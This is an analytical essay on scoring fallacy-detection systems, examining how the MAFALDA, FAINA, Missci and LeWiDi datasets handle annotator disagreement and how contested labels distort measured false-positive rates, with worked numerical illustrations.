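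By contrast, the linguists who relabelled CoCoLoFa disagreed mostly about whether a comment was fallacious. They worked separately, while the MAFALDA team discussed each span until its members agreed or gave up. Those discussions probably settled some of the team's initial doubts about whether a passage was fallacious, and the gold standard doesn't record those doubts. The difference therefore doesn't show that MAFALDA's texts are clearer.

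Anyone counting false positives by whole texts also has to decide whether a text with only optional spans counts as non-fallacious. There could be as many as 14 such texts. A strict tester could add them to the 63 non-fallacious texts, which would increase the negative class by up to 22%.

In the data that Helwe and colleagues released, each entry consists of a start position, an end position and one label. To use the disjunctive metric, a tester has to combine entries with the same positions into a set. No field records whether two labels on the same span are alternatives or both required, although the definition of the gold standard distinguishes these cases.

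### The original scores

Helwe and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and 12 open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They gave each model the definition of a fallacy, the names of the 23 types without their definitions, the full text, and one sentence to judge, but no examples. They then joined neighbouring sentences with the same predicted type into spans.

The researchers scored the results at three levels of detail: the 23 types, three broad categories (emotion, logic and credibility), and fallacy or no fallacy. They also asked four volunteers to annotate 20 randomly chosen texts. The table gives average F1 scores.

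| | Fallacy or not | Three categories | 23 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, full set | 0.627 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| Random guessing, full set | 0.435 | 0.061 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5, 20 texts | 0.338 | 0.095 | 0.034 |
| Random guessing, 20 texts | 0.211 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| Four volunteers, 20 texts | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |

The paper's main results table compares the volunteers' scores on 20 texts with the models' scores on the full set, which makes the models look closer to people than they were. On the same 20 texts, GPT-3.5's detection score was less than half the volunteers', and its score for types was less than a fifth of theirs. All 13 models scored lower on detection on the sample than on the full set, so people might also have done better on the full set.

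GPT-3.5 flagged 199 spans, close to the gold standard's 203, but only 55 of them matched a gold span exactly. It predicted ad hominem 32 times, twice as often as the label appears in the gold standard, and appeal to worse problems 21 times, compared with 8 in the gold standard. Falcon, the weakest model at identifying fallacy types, flagged 625 spans and assigned each an average of 4.8 types.

The volunteers also flagged passages that the gold standard leaves unmarked. Their detection recall averaged 0.829 and their precision 0.737, so by this measure about a quarter of what they flagged was wrong. Part of this error comes from span boundaries, because a volunteer who includes a sound sentence next to a real fallacy gets only partial credit. Even so, a checker with an average volunteer's judgement would appear to produce many false positives.

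### Whether the scores include sound texts

The published averages are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether they include the 63 non-fallacious texts. GPT-3.5's detection precision of 0.701 and recall of 0.669 have a harmonic mean of 0.685, but its published F1 is 0.627. Helwe and colleagues most likely calculated F1 for each text and then averaged the scores.

The reported recall is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Under the paper's rules, recall is 1 on every non-fallacious text, because there is nothing to find. If the average covered all 200 texts, the 63 non-fallacious ones would bring it to at least 0.315. But GPT-3.5's average recall for types is 0.138, and no model exceeds 0.145.

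The team may have used the older rule from the first version of the paper, which sets recall to 0 if a checker flags something in a text where nothing is required. Under both rules, F1 on a non-fallacious text is 1 if the checker flags nothing and 0 if it flags anything. GPT-3.5's average F1 of 0.138 over 200 texts would correspond to a total of about 27.6, so it could have left at most 27 of the 63 non-fallacious texts unflagged. It would then have flagged at least 36 of them, a false-positive rate of at least 57% on whole texts. A program that never flagged anything would have an average F1 of at least 0.315 for types, more than twice GPT-3.5's score.

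The team may instead have averaged only over texts with gold spans, in which case the published scores don't measure how often the models flagged sound texts.

The scores on the 20-text sample don't settle the question. A model that flagged nothing in just one sound text would have had an average F1 of at least 1/20 = 0.05 for types, and none of the 13 models reached 0.05. A random sample of 20 should contain about six sound texts, so either every model flagged all of them or the averages exclude them. The paper could have resolved this by reporting how many of the 63 sound texts the models flagged.

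Singh and colleagues (2026) report that their ModernBERT model flagged 7.9% of MAFALDA's non-fallacious class (5 of 63 items). With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 17%. The model also flagged only 50.5% of the fallacious spans of types that MAFALDA shares with CoCoLoFa, so its low false-positive rate came with many missed fallacies.

These figures can't be compared with the F1 scores above, because they don't use the disjunctive metric and the model was trained on a different fallacy dataset. The F1 scores come from models that are now several generations old, so current language models may score higher on MAFALDA.

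### Do people's scores show that the gold standard is better?

Helwe and colleagues used the volunteers' work to argue for the quality of their gold standard. They treated each volunteer's annotations as the gold standard in turn and scored the other three volunteers against them. Then they compared these scores with the volunteers' average score against MAFALDA's own gold standard.

| Gold standard | Fallacy or not | Three categories | 23 types |
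|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 0.616 | 0.310 | 0.119 |
| Volunteer 2 | 0.649 | 0.304 | 0.098 |
| Volunteer 3 | 0.696 | 0.253 | 0.093 |
| Volunteer 4 | 0.649 | 0.277 | 0.144 |
| MAFALDA | 0.749 | 0.352 | 0.186 |

People matched MAFALDA's gold standard better than they matched each other at every level, and the paper says this shows that the gold standard is superior. But the gold standard accepts several answers for some spans, which makes it easier to match.

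A simple model shows the size of the advantage. Suppose readers always agree on 72% of spans and choose at random between two defensible types on the other 28%. Two readers would then agree on 86%. Each would score 100% against a gold standard that accepts either type on the disputed spans, even if its creators had no better judgement than the readers.

The published gap is larger than this model predicts. For types, MAFALDA's 0.186 is 29% higher than the best volunteer's 0.144 and 64% higher than the average of the four. In detection, MAFALDA's 0.749 is also above the highest volunteer's 0.696, although alternative types make no difference there and only the optional spans could help. So the MAFALDA labels may well be better than one volunteer's, as one would expect after five people had discussed them.

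Agreement with a group's labels does not prove that the labels are correct. If several people guess the weight of an ox, the average will usually be closer to each person's guess than the guesses are to each other, even if everyone overestimates. Labels from a group discussion can similarly fall between the individuals' labels, so individuals may agree with the group's labels more than with each other's.

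The sample is also small, and the four volunteers used very different numbers of labels. For the 20 texts, one used 18 labels, another used 28, and two used 44 each, compared with 30 fallacy labels in the gold standard. In an earlier test with 21 texts, Helwe and colleagues compared annotations from three doctoral students, GPT-4 and themselves. Cohen's kappa between pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.61, averaging 0.30. So four different volunteers could have produced a noticeably different gap.

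A fairer comparison would allow the same number of acceptable answers in both gold standards. Researchers could keep one randomly chosen label for each MAFALDA span and score the volunteers again. They could also pool three volunteers' labels into a disjunctive gold standard and measure how well the fourth volunteer matches it. If the volunteers still matched MAFALDA better than they matched each other, the extra alternatives could not be the reason.

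### Whose disagreements count

The metric gives every acceptable label the same weight. In the first version of their paper, Helwe and colleagues defend this by asking whether a fallacy that 7 annotators reported is less legitimate than one that 9 reported. It probably isn't, but a split of 15 to 1 would produce the same set of two labels, and the single dissenter may have misread the sentence.

A metric could instead give partial credit according to how many annotators chose a label. MAFALDA doesn't have those counts, because its labels come from discussion rather than separate votes. Partial credit would also bring back some of the problem the scheme was designed to solve, since a checker would lose points for a defensible minority reading.

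The alternatives also depend on who took part in the discussion. The five annotators, who also wrote the paper, are two doctoral students, a postdoctoral researcher and two professors, all in computer science. None is a native English speaker, although all the texts are in English. Helwe and colleagues acknowledge that they may be biased, but say that their different countries, religions and political convictions limit the problem. This diversity helps with disagreements about politics, but less with assumptions that computer scientists may share, such as how strictly an everyday argument should follow from its premises.

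The volunteers could provide little outside check on those assumptions. Two were doctoral students in computer science, one was a data scientist and one was a statistics expert. But they took the work seriously, and some spent up to four hours on the 20 texts.

The label a sentence receives can depend heavily on who annotates it. In one example about gun control, the writer says that "reasonable regulations" don't lead to the federal government keeping lists and eventually coming after all gun owners. The sentence is non-fallacious in the gold standard, but Helwe and colleagues report that each volunteer annotated it differently, with labels that included ad populum and false causality. They attribute such difficulties largely to overcomplicated sentences.

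The gold verdict is easy to defend because the writer denies a prediction without offering a premise, so under MAFALDA's definitions there is no argument and therefore no fallacy. A volunteer who missed the word "don't" might have read the sentence as predicting the chain of events it rejects. But a reader could also reasonably think the writer exaggerates the opponents' fears to make the opponents look foolish, which would be a strawman with an unstated conclusion.

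Under the team's gold standard, every flag on this sentence is a false positive. If the team had pooled the volunteers' labels with its own, the sentence would have been an optional span with several acceptable types, and the same flags would have been correct. But pooling would also have made any misreadings acceptable answers. To tell a misreading from a defensible interpretation, the team would have needed to ask the volunteers for their reasons, as in the VariErr study.

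## Requiring several labels or keeping each annotator's labels

A checker's score on a passage with two labels can depend on whether the scheme accepts either label (disjunctive), requires both (multi-label) or compares the checker's output with each annotator's labels separately (parallel).

### One prediction under three readings

A post in FAINA about an American study and a fast-spreading mutation ends by saying that something, shown only as a symbol, is needed. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) shows the labels that the dataset's two annotators, A1 and A2, gave to each word. A1 marked everything after the post's colon as evading the burden of proof, which means stating a position without support as if it were self-evident. A2 marked only the closing words, as doubt.

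The closing words therefore have two labels, leaving aside a hasty generalization that A1 also marked there. The table shows how many false positives and misses a checker gets on these words for each of four possible answers. The last column averages the counts against A1 and A2.

| Checker's answer | Multi-label | Disjunctive | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 0 false positives, 1 miss | 0 false positives, 0 misses | 0.5 false positives, 0.5 misses |
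| Doubt and evading the burden of proof | 0 false positives, 0 misses | 0 false positives, 0 misses | 1 false positive, 0 misses |
| Slogan | 1 false positive, 2 misses | 1 false positive, 1 miss | 1 false positive, 1 miss |
| Nothing | 0 false positives, 2 misses | 0 false positives, 1 miss | 0 false positives, 1 miss |

A checker that answers "doubt" has an F1 of 0.67 under the multi-label reading, 1 under the disjunctive reading and 0.5 under the parallel reading. A checker that gives both labels scores perfectly under the first two readings, but under the parallel reading one of its two labels is a false positive against each annotator's gold standard.

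These are errors in classification. In detection, any flag on the closing words is correct under all three schemes, because both annotators saw a fallacy there. They disagreed about the middle of the post, where A1 included the claim about the mutation in the span labelled as evading the burden of proof and A2 left it unmarked.

Multi-label annotation can't express that disagreement, since a passage can't both contain a fallacy and be free of fallacies. If a team simply pooled the labels, a checker would have to flag the claim as A1 did, and one that agreed with A2 would get a miss. Under the disjunctive scheme, a checker could flag the claim or not without penalty. With parallel annotation, a checker that flags the claim gets half a false positive on average, and one that doesn't gets half a miss.

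### How FAINA's annotators worked

FAINA combines the multi-label and parallel schemes. Each annotator could mark overlapping fallacies, and all of one annotator's labels count as required. The dataset keeps the two annotators' sets of labels separate.

Ramponi and colleagues selected the 1,440 posts by taking the ten most liked and shared posts for each month and topic from 2019 to 2022, with limits on how often one author could appear. They began with 41 fallacy types from earlier work and reduced them to 20 after a pilot on 15% of the data. Both annotators were native speakers with a background in linguistics and language technology.

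The two annotators held five rounds of labelling and discussion, in which they corrected mistakes but kept disagreements where both could defend their labels. After each round they updated the guidelines and their earlier annotations, and at the end they rechecked all the posts for consistency. The work took about 380 person-hours, or 16 minutes per post.

This procedure relies on annotators to recognise their own mistakes. FAINA's annotators talked to each other and knew whose label they were discussing, whereas VariErr's reviewed unsigned explanations. A persuasive colleague could therefore have talked a FAINA annotator out of a defensible label, or an annotator could have defended a mistake.

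A1 marked 5,279 of the 11,064 spans and A2 marked 5,785. A2 marked more mainly because of loaded language (1,420 cases to A1's 1,064) and vagueness (802 to 536), both of which are matters of degree.

Testers could calculate a false-positive rate for whole posts separately for A1 and A2, using the posts each annotator left unmarked as the negative class. Each annotator marked nearly four spans per post on average, so there are probably few such posts. Popular posts on migration, climate change and public health are also likely to contain more charged language than ordinary ones.

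### Scoring against two annotators

Ramponi and colleagues calculate precision, recall and F1 against annotator A1's labels, then against A2's, and average the results. FAINA's metric, like MAFALDA's, gives partial credit for partly matching spans, but it measures the overlap in tokens.

Suppose a checker marks the last four tokens of the mutation post as evading the burden of proof. Against A1, the flag's precision is 1 because it lies entirely within A1's span, but its recall is only 4/13, or about 0.31, because that span is 13 tokens long. Against A2, both scores are 0 because its fallacy type doesn't match A2's. Averaged over the two annotators, the flag's precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.15.

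The researchers score each checker in two modes. Strict mode gives credit only for the exact type. Soft mode also gives half credit when the checker predicts the immediate parent of the correct type in FAINA's hierarchy of fallacies. For example, red herring is the parent of appeal to authority, so a checker that answers "red herring" for an appeal to authority gets half credit. The reverse error, answering "appeal to authority" for a red herring, gets no credit, although the two types are just as close.

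When annotators disagree, no single answer can get a perfect score averaged over all of them. If we ignore positions in the text, A1 found appeal to authority, vagueness, evading the burden of proof and hasty generalization in the mutation post, while A2 found appeal to authority, vagueness and doubt. The table shows average F1 for this post alone.

| Checker's answer | F1 against A1 | F1 against A2 | Average |
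|---|---|---|---|
| Only the two types both annotators gave | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| A1's four types | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| A2's three types | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| All five types | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

A checker that exactly reproduces either expert's labels loses a fifth of the available score. The cautious answer scores lowest, and the highest-scoring answer includes every fallacy type that any annotator gave.

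This pattern follows from the formula for F1, which is twice the number of true positives divided by the combined number of checker labels and gold labels. Adding a label that only one annotator gave raises F1 against that annotator and lowers it against the other. If the checker's two scores are similar, the gain is larger than the loss. Ramponi and colleagues say they average the scores to avoid favouring models that predict too many or too few fallacies. Averaging prevents the annotator with more spans from counting for more, but flagging disputed passages still raises a checker's average F1. A false-positive rate averaged in the same way would count half an error for each disputed passage the checker flagged.

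The trained models in the 2025 paper have separate outputs for A1 and A2, so they can avoid choosing between annotators. Each output is apparently scored against the annotator it imitates. The untrained language models in the same paper give one answer, which the researchers compare with both sets of labels. This favours the trained models, though the gap in the results is much too large for this to be the main reason.

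### Results on FAINA

The 2025 paper's best model for finding spans of all 20 types builds on AlBERTo, a language model trained on Italian tweets. On a scale from 0 to 100, it reached a precision of 47.6, a recall of 25.6 and an F1 of 33.3 in strict mode. Its F1 in soft mode was 37.0. Its strict F1 was 32.1 against A1 and 34.4 against A2.

Two language models that received definitions but no examples scored far lower, with a strict F1 of 3.4 for Llama 3 8B and 4.2 for Mixtral 8x7B. Both models are small by current standards and come from papers published in 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about newer models. The scores also partly measure whether a model could follow the required output format. In a sample of its responses to the span tasks, Llama 3 answered in only 20% to 34% of cases and otherwise mostly continued the prompt.

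The prompt may have increased false positives. The models were told that there was no limit on the number of fallacies and that it was "really important" to identify all of them. They could answer "None", but a more neutral prompt might have produced fewer flags.

FadeIT, a competition at EVALITA 2026, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology, also used FAINA. Seven teams submitted 25 sets of predictions, nine of them for spans. Ramponi and Tonelli held back 288 posts for testing and gave the teams the other 1,152. The table shows the best result from each team that attempted the span task, along with the result of the organisers' AlBERTo model on the same test posts.

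| System | Precision, strict | Recall, strict | F1, strict | F1, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiGRO | 47.8 | 37.7 | 42.1 | 45.0 |
| PuDy | 27.7 | 37.8 | 32.0 | 50.9 |
| Organisers' AlBERTo model | 48.8 | 26.9 | 34.7 | 37.9 |
| RBG-AI | 19.5 | 25.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 |

TiGRO scored 42.1, about seven points higher than the organisers' model, by finding more of the marked fallacies at almost the same precision. Its score can be fairly compared with that model's, but not directly with the 33.3 from 2025, which is an average over five different splits of the data.

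PuDy won the official ranking, which used soft mode, although its strict F1 was lower than that of the organisers' model. Its training method also taught the model to recognise the parent type of each labelled fallacy, which earns credit in soft mode. Recall rose from 37.8 in strict mode to 60.9 in soft mode. Because parent matches earn half credit, that gain requires parent matches equivalent to about 46% of the gold spans, on top of exact matches equivalent to 38%. This high total suggests that some spans earned credit twice, once for the exact type and once for its parent. The metric is based on the propaganda metric that adds up matches, which would allow such double counting.

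Soft mode was designed to penalize near misses less than serious errors, but here it changed which system won. Strict precision is more informative about false positives. In strict mode, PuDy's system received credit for little more than a quarter of its predictions. But strict precision does not separate flags on passages that neither annotator marked from wrong fallacy types and badly placed boundaries.

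Six teams tried the easier task of naming the fallacy types in a post without locating them. TiGRO again came first, with an F1 of 56.4. UNICA had the best system based on a large language model, which used an OpenAI model with selected examples and scored 49.7. When every fallacy type counted equally, UNICA's system did better than TiGRO's (36.8 to 33.4), mainly because it identified rare types for which the trained models had few training examples.

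Only one team, Label, trained a classifier to predict each of the two annotators' labels separately. The classifier's F1 was about 39, slightly lower than the team got by applying a simple cut-off to a language model's scores. One team's result is weak evidence that modelling disagreement doesn't help. The cut-off version had a precision of only 27.6, so more than seven in ten of the fallacy types it named did not match the annotators' labels.

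Neither paper scores A1 against A2 with the same metric. Doing so would show how far 42.1 is from a second expert's score and would require no new annotation.

### Alternative labels and second fallacies in Missci

Missci requires several labels together ("and") in some cases and accepts alternative labels ("or") in others, depending on the structure of the argument. Glockner and colleagues treat each false health claim as the conclusion of an argument that starts from a real scientific finding and has one or more gaps in its reasoning. For each gap, an annotator writes a fallacious premise that would close the gap if it were true, and names the fallacy.

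In one argument, someone concludes that hydroxychloroquine cures Covid-19 because a study found that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus. The experiments used cells rather than people, and they used the virus behind the earlier SARS outbreak. If the researchers had tested people, the argument would still rely on the wrong virus, so a complete analysis has to name both faults.

Another argument is that Covid-19 vaccines inhibit the repair of DNA damage because the virus's spike protein was found to do so. One way to fill the gap in this argument is to use "spike protein" without distinguishing the virus's protein from the one linked to the vaccine, which is ambiguity. Another is to assume that the two proteins behave alike, which is a false equivalence. A study of the vaccine's own protein would remove both faults. Both labels describe the same gap, so a checker needs to give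 only one.

The dataset has 184 arguments with 435 gaps ("fallacious reasoning lines" in the paper) and 550 interchangeable fallacy labels. Each gap has at least one label, so the remaining 115 labels can provide alternatives for at most 26% of the gaps, which is close to the 28% of spans with alternatives in MAFALDA.

At least two annotators worked on each argument independently, and each could list interchangeable labels. The main annotator, a master's student in biology, then matched the entries that filled the same gap, chose or rewrote the clearest wording, and kept the different fallacy types as alternatives. The main annotator discarded labels only when they were clearly unjustified and couldn't be corrected, and one of the paper's authors checked every merged argument. An entry found by only one annotator could therefore remain as a required fallacy if it filled a gap that no other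 entry did.

Missci's guidelines removed some alternatives before this stage. If two types described the same flawed reasoning at different levels of detail, annotators had to choose the more specific one. They also had to avoid the label "fallacy of exclusion" (ignoring relevant evidence) when a more specific type fitted, because that label could apply to almost every gap. A checker that gives the broad type can therefore be marked wrong on Missci, whereas FAINA's soft mode would give it half credit.

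Glockner and colleagues report scores both for accepting any one of the interchangeable labels and for requiring all of them. With definitions in the prompt, GPT-4's first answer matched one of the accepted labels for 31.7% of the gaps. Requiring all the interchangeable labels gave an F1 of 0.297. These similar figures don't show how much the choice of scheme matters, because the first measure considers one answer per gap and the second considers the model's whole list.

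A manual check suggests that the accepted labels are incomplete. The researchers examined 60 of GPT-4's answers from this setup, half of which the automatic scoring had marked correct. They estimated that 48% of all its answers gave a premise that filled the gap and correctly named the fallacy in that premise. The automatic scoring had accepted only 32%, so at least 16% of the answers were defensible but matched no gold label.

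GPT-4 did much better, with 74% accuracy, when the researchers gave it the annotator's fallacious premise and asked only for the type. Some of the improvement comes from the task being easier, since annotators had written each premise to fit a particular type. But the result also fits the paper's view that a fallacy has a definite type only after someone has written out the missing premise. Before that, a checker and an annotator may disagree simply because they completed the argument differently.

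### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If three of four annotators call a passage fallacious, the gold standard is 0.75 for "fallacy" and 0.25 for "no fallacy", and the checker has to predict those shares. Manhattan distance, a common score for such predictions, adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares.

A checker that predicts 0.60 and 0.40 gets |0.75 − 0.60| + |0.25 − 0.40| = 0.30. A perfect score is 0, and the worst possible score when the annotators are unanimous is 2. A checker that gives the passage a probability of 1 of being fallacious gets 0.50, and one that gives it a probability of 0 gets 1.50. Agreeing with the majority therefore scores much better than agreeing with the minority, but overconfidence still worsens the score.

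*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of a competition on learning with disagreement. For datasets with categories as labels, the competition replaced the cross-entropy score of earlier editions with this distance. The lowest possible cross-entropy depends on how divided the annotators are, which makes results on contested and clear passages hard to compare. For the 0.75–0.25 split, even a perfect prediction scores about 0.56.

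Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and natural language inference, none of which contains fallacy labels. For the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings, the organisers used a distance that also accounts for how far apart two ratings are.

Averaging annotators' scores can hide their disagreement. In the paraphrase data, four annotators judged whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 suggests a weak paraphrase, although none of the annotators judged it to be one.

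The competition's second task was to predict each annotator's answer. For yes-or-no labels, the score is the share of annotators whose answer the system got wrong. Suppose three annotators call a passage fallacious and Dana does not. A system that predicts one dissenter but picks the wrong person makes two errors out of four, even though it predicts the three-to-one split correctly. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model could predict annotators' answers effectively from examples of their earlier ones, and that combining those predictions gave competitive soft labels.

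Fallacy datasets could use either task, but they would need a different kind of soft label if annotators can mark several types. Annotators of the VariErr data could choose more than one answer, so the organisers recorded a separate yes-or-no split for each answer. A fallacy dataset would have one split for ad hominem and another for strawman, for example.

Soft labels also preserve mistakes. The competition used only the labels from the first round of VariErr, before the annotators' review. A system could therefore lose points for giving no weight to a label that the annotator who chose it later rejected.

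The number of annotators matters even more. With two, the share who see a fallacy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose 80% of careful readers would call a passage fallacious. If two careful readers are chosen at random to annotate it, both will flag it 64% of the time, only one will 32% of the time, and neither will 4% of the time.

Suppose 80% of annotators would call a passage fallacious. If two annotators label it, a checker that correctly predicts 80% will have an average Manhattan distance of 0.51 from the soft labels. A checker that predicts 100% will average 0.40, which is a better score because lower distances are better. With five annotators, the accurate checker averages 0.26 and the overconfident one still averages 0.40. Soft labels made from FAINA's two annotators could therefore reward a checker for being too confident that disputed passages are fallacious.

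## How contested labels raise or lower the measured false-positive rate

Contested labels raise the measured false-positive rate when annotators label fallacious passages as sound and the checker flags them. They lower it when annotators and the checker both see a fallacy in sound passages. Calculating these effects requires assuming that every passage is either fallacious or sound, even if annotators can't always tell which. That may not hold for some passages, but without the assumption there is no true rate to compare with the measured one.

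### When annotators and checker err independently

Five shares determine the measured rate:

- p is the share of passages that are fallacious.
- a is the share of fallacious passages that annotators catch.
- b is the share of sound passages that annotators pass as "no fallacy".
- t is the share of fallacious passages that the checker flags.
- f is the share of sound passages that the checker flags, which is its true false-positive rate.

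Suppose the checker's verdict depends only on whether a passage is fallacious and not on how the annotators labelled it. The negative class contains the fallacies that annotators missed, p(1 − a), and the sound passages that they passed, (1 − p)b. The checker flags a share t of the missed fallacies and a share f of the sound passages, so:

Measured rate = [p(1 − a)t + (1 − p)bf] / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b]

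In an invented example, half of 1,000 passages are fallacious. Annotators correctly label 80% of the fallacious passages and 90% of the sound ones. The checker detects 90% of the fallacious passages, and its actual false-positive rate is 10%.

| | Passages | Gold label: fallacy | Gold label: no fallacy | Flags in the "no fallacy" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacious | 500 | 400 | 100 | 90 |
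| Sound | 500 | 50 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 135 |

The measured rate is 135/550, or 24.5%, instead of 10%. Two-thirds of the apparent false positives are real fallacies that the annotators missed.

The formula is easier to read with w for the share of the negative class that is actually fallacious, here 100/550 or 18.2%:

Measured rate = f + w(t − f)

If annotators catch every fallacy, w is 0 and the measured rate equals the true rate, whatever the value of b. Suppose they caught all 500 fallacies but labeled only half of the sound passages as sound. The negative class would shrink to 250 passages, the checker would flag 25 of them, and the rate would still be 10%. The rate doesn't change because, under independence, the mislabeled sound passages include flagged and unflagged ones in the same proportion as the passages that remain.

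Annotation errors inflate the measured false-positive rate only if annotators miss some fallacies, although labeling sound passages as fallacious can then inflate it further. If annotators catch 80% of fallacies but label only half of the sound passages as sound, the missed fallacies make up a larger share of the smaller set labeled sound, and the measured rate reaches 115/350, or 32.9%.

The inflation also depends on how common fallacies are. With the other four values unchanged, the illustration gives these results:

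| Share of passages that are fallacious | Measured rate (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.4% |
| 10% | 11.9% |
| 50% | 24.5% |
| 80% | 47.6% |

Missed fallacies therefore barely affect the measured false-positive rate on ordinary prose, but they can account for most of it on a dataset built to contain many fallacies. MAFALDA relabelled texts that had counted as non-fallacious, many of which workers had checked for only one type of fallacy. The new annotators found a fallacy in 11% to 45% of them. If the new labels are right, this share is w, and the checker in the illustration would have had a measured rate of 19% to 46% on the old labels.

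This error inflates the measured rate more for checkers that detect more fallacies. A perfect checker would have a measured rate of 18.2% in the illustration, because it would flag all 100 fallacies that the annotators missed. A weaker checker that detects only 50% of fallacies and wrongly flags 15% of sound passages would have a measured rate of 21.4%. Its true rate is higher than the original checker's, but its measured rate is lower than the original's 24.5% because it flags only half of the fallacies that the annotators missed.

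Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* examined tests for infection with the bacterium Campylobacter, using 623 patient samples. The usual reference test, growing bacteria from a sample, misses many infections but almost never gives a false positive. When a newer test detects an infection that the culture missed, the comparison counts the correct result as a false positive. After a statistical correction, two of the newer tests had estimated false-positive rates of 2.1% and 0.9%.

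### Why agreement figures do not reveal the inflation

Readers can't work out from a published kappa how much the measured false-positive rate is inflated. Both kinds of annotator mistake affect kappa, but if the checker's errors are independent of the annotators', the rate is inflated only when annotators miss fallacies. The two linguists who relabelled CoCoLoFa comments had a kappa of 0.28 for "none". The table shows three invented pairs of equally skilled annotators who would all reach that value if half the passages were fallacious. The checker is the one from the illustration, with a true false-positive rate of 10%.

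| Fallacies each annotator catches | Sound passages each annotator passes | Kappa | Measured rate with one annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 0.28 | 10% |
| 76% | 76% | 0.28 | 29% |
| 44% | 100% | 0.28 | 39% |

The annotators in the top row label many non-fallacious arguments as fallacies, and those in the bottom row miss more than half of the fallacies. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* proposes a kappa-based correction for medical tests when both the test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable interpretations. It found that uncorrected estimates of sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) are too low. A similar correction for fallacy labels would require knowing both kappa and whether the annotators tend to over-label fallacies or miss them.

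### When annotators and checker make the same mistakes

Independence is a convenient assumption, but often a poor one. Without it, the measured rate is still an average over the two parts of the negative class:

Measured rate = w × (flag rate on missed fallacies) + (1 − w) × (flag rate on sound passages that annotators passed)

Each of these flag rates can differ from the checker's overall rates. The fallacies that annotators miss are probably subtler than average, so the checker may miss many of them too. If it flagged only 50 of the 100 fallacies that annotators missed in the first illustration, the measured false-positive rate would be 95/550, or 17.3%. If it flagged none, the measured rate would be 8.2%, below the true 10%.

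*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example of this effect. One in five patients is ill, and the reference test detects half of them with no false positives. A new test with independent errors has a measured false-positive rate of 17.8%, although its true rate, worked out from the other figures, is about 10%. If the two tests tend to detect the same patients, the new test looks better on both measures. With a correlation of 0.4 among the ill, its measured false-positive rate falls to 16.0% and its apparent sensitivity rises from 80% to 96%.

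When annotators and a checker mistake the same sound arguments for fallacies, the labels can hide the checker's false positives. In a hypothetical set of 100 sound arguments, 20 look like fallacies, such as an honest appeal to a cardiologist. The checker flags exactly those 20, so its true false-positive rate is 20%. The annotators label 15 of the same 20 as fallacies. That leaves 85 arguments labeled sound, of which the checker flags 5, so its measured rate is 5/85, or 5.9%.

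Suppose a checker wrongly flags 20 sound arguments, 15 of which are mislabeled as fallacies. The scoring counts those 15 flags as correct. If the test also contains 100 correctly labeled fallacies and the checker flags 90 of them, its measured precision is 105/110, or 95%, while its true precision is 90/110, or 82%. A reader could not detect the over-flagging from the scores.

If the annotators had mislabelled 15 of the 100 sound arguments at random, about 3 of those 15 would have been among the 20 that the checker flags, and the measured rate would still have been about 17/85, or 20%. The measured rate is lower because the annotators and the checker make mistakes on the same arguments.

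A team may try to avoid these errors by discarding disputed passages. Suppose a second group of annotators recognises the 15 arguments as sound, and the team drops them because the two groups disagree. The negative class again has 85 arguments with 5 flags, a rate of 5.9%. Dropping the 15 arguments stops them from being wrongly counted as true positives, but it also excludes three-quarters of the checker's errors on sound arguments from the false-positive rate.

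A checker is likely to share some of the annotators' mistakes. Items that are hard for every annotator, which Chew and colleagues treat as a separate source of error, may also be hard for a checker. A checker can also learn mistakes from its training labels, so one trained on CoCoLoFa could learn to flag valid comments like the 12 that the linguists found labeled as fallacies.

Language models also share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares the accuracy of a panel of models with a simulation in which each model keeps its own error pattern but votes independently. According to its title, nine models provided about as much information as two independent votes. If a model helps label a dataset, a checker built on a similar model may therefore repeat the errors in the labels.

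### Texts on which annotators split

Ana and Ben, the imaginary annotators with a detection kappa of 0.50, agreed that 35 of 100 texts were fallacious and 40 were not, and disagreed on the other 25. Suppose a checker flags 30 of the agreed fallacies, 4 of the agreed non-fallacies and 15 of the disputed texts. Its false-positive rate depends on how the tester treats the disputed texts.

| Treatment of the split texts (illustration) | Size of negative class | False positives | Rate |
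|---|---|---|---|
| Count as fallacies | 40 | 4 | 10.0% |
| Drop | 40 | 4 | 10.0% |
| Count each as half fallacious | 52.5 | 11.5 | 21.9% |
| Count as non-fallacies | 65 | 19 | 29.2% |

When two readers disagree about whether a text is fallacious, a tester can defend counting it either way. Counting it as a fallacy assumes that one careful reader's objection is enough and that the other reader missed something. Counting it as a non-fallacy gives the writer the benefit of the doubt, because a text is then fallacious only if both readers say so. The second rule seems more suitable for a tool that accuses people of bad reasoning, and it produces the higher false-positive rate.

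Dropping the split texts leaves a false-positive rate that covers only texts on which the annotators agreed. That rate applies to other texts only if the checker flags split texts and agreed non-fallacies at the same rate, but here it flags 60% of the former and 10% of the latter. People who use a checker will also give it disputable texts, since they can't remove them in advance.

The half-and-half rule gives the same result as scoring the checker against each annotator and pooling the counts. Its 21.9% is the chance that the checker flags a text, given that a randomly chosen annotator has called it non-fallacious. A tester could also accept either verdict on split texts, as MAFALDA's ⊥ label allows. If those texts stayed in the denominator, the rate would be 4/65, or 6.2%, because the 25 split texts would count as negatives but could never count as false positives.

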